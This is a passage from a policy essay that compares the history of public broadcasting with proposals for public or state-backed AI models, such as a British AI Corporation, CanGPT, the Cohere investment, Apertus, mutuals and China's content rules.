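The American radio system also let two networks become dominant. The accord might favour large companies less than the commission's procedures did, because its checks apply only to developers of the most advanced models. A small college would not have to pay for an audit. But the six signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Congress might later adopt those standards. Trump's adviser David Sacks sees the accord as proof that companies are "accepting responsibility". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that companies earn trust through safety. That would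 give them a commercial reason to keep their promises, but a weaker one when customers cannot see whether they have kept them.

### Would a "BBC for AI" pay for itself?

An essay published by Chatham House, a London think tank, proposes a British AI Corporation modelled roughly on the BBC. Its charter would commit it to fairness, honesty and creativity. The state would provide about £250 million to start it and give it preferential access to public computers. After that, it would get most of its income from the people and organisations using its products, including government departments. If a feature turned out to make society less fair, the corporation could charge more for it or switch it off.

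According to the proposal, this funding was one reason for the BBC's early success, because a broadcaster that took a cut of every radio set sold had to find uses for radio that people wanted. This is partly right, since the British Broadcasting Company's royalties and its share of the licence fee did grow when more people took up radio.

But the royalty worked badly, because so many people built their own sets. Even the licences issued for the company's own sets by March 1923 were worth only £20,000 a year to the company. The royalty had ended before the public corporation took over. That corporation, the BBC that the proposal would imitate, has always relied mainly on the licence fee.

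Listeners had to pay that fee whether they liked the programmes or not. The company also had no domestic competitor, and its members were protected from competition from foreign sets. To copy these arrangements for AI, Britain would have to charge everyone who used any assistant, give the money to one organisation and shut out its rivals. A corporation that depended on people choosing its products would be more like an ordinary software company. It would also have to pay for the computing behind every answer.

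Commercial television offers another reason to doubt the plan. In the 1950s ITV took most of the viewing in homes that could receive both channels. The BBC kept its income because viewers owed the licence fee whichever channel they watched. If its income had depended on how much people watched it, it would have had to copy ITV or shrink. The early BBC is therefore a better argument for a compulsory charge than for self-funding.

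The £250 million would also be small next to competitors' funding. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in September 2026, well over fifty times as much. Chatham House's proposal would use the money to hire hundreds of experts for several years. They might build good products on existing models, but the money would not pay for a leading model.

The proposal leaves open who would appoint the managers. The power of appointment mattered a great deal at the BBC, where the governors gave way over money in 1926 after a minister hinted that he could replace them all.

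Smaller ideas would give the BBC a role in AI. David Reid of Liverpool Hope University has proposed "Reith 2.0", a locally run language model with teaching material about AI, which he compares to the BBC's Computer Literacy Project of the 1980s. The BBC has looked at training a model on its own archive. A spokesperson told Arab News that only the BBC would be able to use the results, so the model would help its producers but would not give the public another assistant.

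### CanGPT and the stake in Cohere

McKelvey, who teaches at Concordia University, makes a similar proposal for Canada. *Could a national, public 'CanGPT' be Canada's answer to ChatGPT?* suggests that Parliament sponsor an AI model and widen the mandate of a body such as the CBC to provide it. The model could be trained on the CBC's archive, government data and works in the public domain. Canadians would debate its limits through democratic institutions instead of leaving companies to set them. McKelvey favours a small model that people could run on their own machines, and admits that nobody has settled how to fund it, update it or keep it competitive.

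The Canadian government has a chatbot, CANChat, but built it only for federal public servants (Government of Canada). In October 2026 the government made its largest recent commitment, saying it would buy a stake of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a private Toronto company. The Prime Minister of Canada's 2026 announcement, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, lists what Cohere promised in return, including 1,000 technical jobs, C$1.7 billion of computing infrastructure and a Canadian headquarters. None of the promises concerns the answers its models give the public.

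*Why Canada invested in Cohere* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, wants government stakes in firms like Cohere to keep successful companies in the country. This is industrial policy, and Cohere focuses more on businesses and governments than on consumers (*Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty*, Digital Journal, 2026). Canada created a public broadcaster in the 1930s because it worried about what its citizens heard, but the Cohere investment does little about what they read in ChatGPT.

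State shareholdings can become a means of control, as they did when the German government bought a majority of the news agency Dradag. Nothing in the announcement of Canada's stake in Cohere suggests that the government plans to influence the company's models. But it will pay for the stake in stages and check the company's progress along the way, so ministers will have regular opportunities to make further demands.

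### What Apertus has achieved

Apertus is the best evidence on whether a public body can build a useful AI model. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025, with its weights, training data and methods open to anyone. According to Swisscom (2025), a telecommunications company that also contributed, the supercomputing centre provided more than 10 million GPU hours for Apertus and related research, and the board that oversees the federal universities added money.

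The Italian-speaking canton of Ticino uses the model to translate government documents that it does not want to send to a commercial provider. Bajour, a news site in Basel, uses it to prepare political news and to search years of transcripts for politicians who have changed position (CSCS (2026)). Providing a model for these uses is closer to supplying a newsroom with equipment than to running a radio station.

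Objectors say that the public will not use a second-rate assistant. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI Has Shown It Cannot Be Trusted. Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026) replies that Apertus, though a year or two behind the leading models, is good enough for most purposes, and that a country can build such a model for a tiny fraction of what the big companies spend. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, also put the gap at about two years when the model came out, but he called that "enormous" in a field that moves every three months (Ibrahim, 2026, *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*).

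Whether a two-year gap matters depends on the task. Artificialy often prefers Apertus for translation. Liip, a Zurich agency, tested it for answering citizens' questions and found that version 1.5 was better than the original but still trailed commercial models on faithfulness. Faithfulness is the extent to which the available sources support every part of an answer. Liip had not yet used Apertus for a client. An assistant needs faithfulness if the public is to rely on it for information, so "good enough" is a weaker reply here than it is for paperwork.

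Public use is hard to measure. By September 2026 people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, but its community lead knew of only about 70 organisations running it. He also said it was never meant to rival ChatGPT. The developers have had little feedback from ordinary users and hope to get more from volunteers through Lumo, an assistant made by the Swiss company Proton (Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026)). A public AI service would have to persuade people to leave products they already use, often for free, whereas the early BBC did not have to win its audience from established rivals.

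### Could a government capture a public model?

Advocates of public AI want elected bodies to oversee it, but that oversight could let a government slant its answers. The Canadian cabinet appoints the CBC's directors, and ministers kept Labour politicians off the BBC during the General Strike without openly taking it over. Demos, a British think tank, told a parliamentary committee that 512 of the world's 606 public or state media outlets counted as "captured" or "controlled" in 2025. That figure shows that independence is unusual, but not how often independent broadcasters lose it, because the total includes outlets that governments have always run.

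Apertus has a safeguard that no broadcaster had. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* describes the model's training data, methods and alignment principles (the rules meant to shape its behaviour) as fully documented. If a future government made the developers slant the model, outsiders could compare the new version with the old one, and anyone could keep running the old one. Germans in 1933 could not keep a copy of the previous year's radio service. But the old model would slowly go out of date, and most people would probably stay with the service they already used.

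### A reserved share

Another option is to leave the companies alone and reserve resources for non-profits, most obviously computing time, as Wagner and Hatfield tried to do with radio channels. Britain announced funding in June 2026 to give open-source developers access to computers (Saran 2026, *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI*). California passed a law in 2025 to plan a public computing service called CalCompute, with a report due by January 2027. According to *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc 2026), Current AI, a non-profit backed by France, Google DeepMind and the software company Salesforce, has commitments of $400 million to build a free public alternative to the big companies' models.

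None of these schemes reserves a fixed share for nonprofits, as the 1934 amendment would have done, so businesses can use public machines too. Constantin (2026), in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*, reports that the private firm Cosine will train a model on Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer, with partners including BT and HSBC. That may be a sensible use of the machine, but the computing time Cosine uses will not be available to universities or charities.

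One of the strongest objections to the Wagner-Hatfield amendment was that a free channel would be of little use to a college that could not afford a transmitter. A grant of computing time overcomes this objection because it covers much of the cost of building a model, though answering the public's questions is a separate expense. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) describes a service that lets anyone talk to Apertus, for which Public AI had set aside more than 115,000 chip-hours. That is enough to run about 160 chips for a month, and little more than 1 per cent of what the supercomputing centre gave for training and research.

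Reserved computers also lose their value, unlike reserved channels. The FM frequencies that American regulators set aside in 1945 still work, but a chip bought in 2026 will be outdated within a few years, so a government would have to keep buying new ones. That makes a computing reserve more like the federal money for American public broadcasting, which Congress took away in 2025, than like the channels, which the stations kept.

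Someone would also have to divide the reserve. Dill raised the same difficulty about the non-profit quarter of radio. Apertus already takes a significant part of Switzerland's public computing capacity, and its community lead acknowledges that people disagree about this. Open models may reduce the problem, because a hundred organisations can adapt one model without each training its own, but they would then share its weaknesses.

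Reserving only computing time may not be enough for a non-profit assistant to reach the public. Most television sets could not receive most of the channels reserved for education in 1952, and an assistant that nobody comes across would have much the same problem. A guaranteed place on a search page or a new phone might be a closer equivalent to a good channel. It would cost the public little, but the companies that control those places would strongly resist it.

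### Associations and mutuals

No leading AI assistant is owned by its users. The nearest British proposals concern the BBC. Co-operatives UK's *A BBC based on membership* (2026) would keep the BBC's charter but have the public own the corporation and hold it to account. Common Wealth's *Our Mutual Friend*, an earlier plan, argues that making the BBC a mutual would protect it from government interference. If a mutual BBC later ran an AI assistant, its members could have a say in the assistant's rules.

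Unlike the Dutch system, these plans would put the whole public into one organisation, where a majority could outvote everyone else. Dutch Catholics and socialists had separate associations, and neither could change the other's programmes.

Member-run AI exists on a small scale. READ-COOP, a European cooperative based in Austria whose members include archives and universities, runs Transkribus, which transcribes historical handwriting. A church or trade union could offer a similar service for public information by adapting an open model, choosing the sources it draws on and charging members to use it. It would not need a licence or a share of airtime. The Dutch government kept revolutionary socialists off the air by refusing them a licence, but it would find it harder today to stop a group from running a model on its own computers.

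The Dutch associations, however, already had many members before they began broadcasting, and their unions, newspapers and sports clubs helped keep them. Few organisations now have that kind of loyalty, which was already fading in the Netherlands by the 1960s. GPT-NL, the Dutch public language model begun in 2023, is the work of three research and public bodies, not separate religious or political groups.

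Associations might also divide people more than Dutch radio did. A Protestant could listen to the socialist VARA out of curiosity, and every association's guide listed the others' programmes. Members who asked only their own group's assistant would not come across other groups' answers by accident. Supporters of plural media could reply that a single widely used assistant is riskier, because its mistakes and omissions reach everybody. Both risks are real, and requiring associations to publish their assistants' instructions and sources would reduce the risk of division.

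### State control in China

China leaves most of its AI companies privately owned but controls the content their products show the public. Rules in force since August 2023 require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit anything that incites people to overthrow the state. A company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

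A technical standard issued in 2024 turned these principles into a test. A company must write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of its model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones, which cover subjects such as China's political system and history. The limit on refusing permitted questions means that the model cannot avoid politics altogether and has to discuss it in an approved way.

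China's system for AI resembles German radio in the late 1920s more than Soviet radio, since companies make the product while officials supervise its political content. The comparison with 1933 is less useful because the Nazis took over a system that other parties had built, whereas China's ruling party wrote the rules for its own use and faces no competitive election. The German lesson, that a new government can take over controls its predecessors built, applies better to democracies. For example, a president who orders agencies to buy only "neutral" models also gives the next president a way to define neutrality.

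The Chinese government presents its rules as a balance between development and security. In support of this, political control has not stopped companies such as Alibaba from building open-weight models that developers use around the world. But publishing the weights loosens that control, because others can then retrain the model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to answer questions that the original avoided. People abroad who use the original still get its restrictions, often without knowing what it leaves out.

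The Chinese state can decide which assistants the public in China may use, much as a Soviet exchange controlled what came through the loudspeaker. The effect on opinion will be hard to measure. The German estimates relied on districts with poor reception and on free elections before 1933, and neither exists for a nationwide online service in a one-party state.

### Which options are closing?

A democracy probably can no longer create a national monopoly in AI like the one the BBC had in broadcasting. In 1922 hardly anyone in Britain owned a receiver, and the Postmaster General could refuse every other applicant for a broadcasting licence. Millions of people now use AI assistants from several companies, many of them foreign, and a government would have to take those assistants away.

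CanGPT is getting harder to achieve, though no law prevents it. Once Canada owns part of Cohere, ministers will have a financial reason not to set up a free competitor. Cohere's focus on businesses leaves some room for a public service for citizens, but such a service would need its own funding, and its supporters have not said where that would come from.

The BBC's charter ends in December 2027, and ministers could write a duty to provide an AI service into the next one without creating a new organisation. The culture department already wants the BBC to help people understand AI and judge whether its output is reliable, according to *BBC tapped to stop Britain being baffled by AI*. But Demos says the BBC's public income has fallen by more than a third in real terms over 15 years, so a new duty without new money would take money from programmes.

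The US Congress could still turn the accord into law and add duties about public information that the companies have not volunteered. This will become harder if the signatories' own standards become normal practice first, as happened with the networks between 1927 and 1934. Reserving computing time is easiest before a new machine has users, for the same reason that FM channels were easy to reserve in 1945. Governments that are still planning such machines, as California is, can reserve time without taking it away from anyone.
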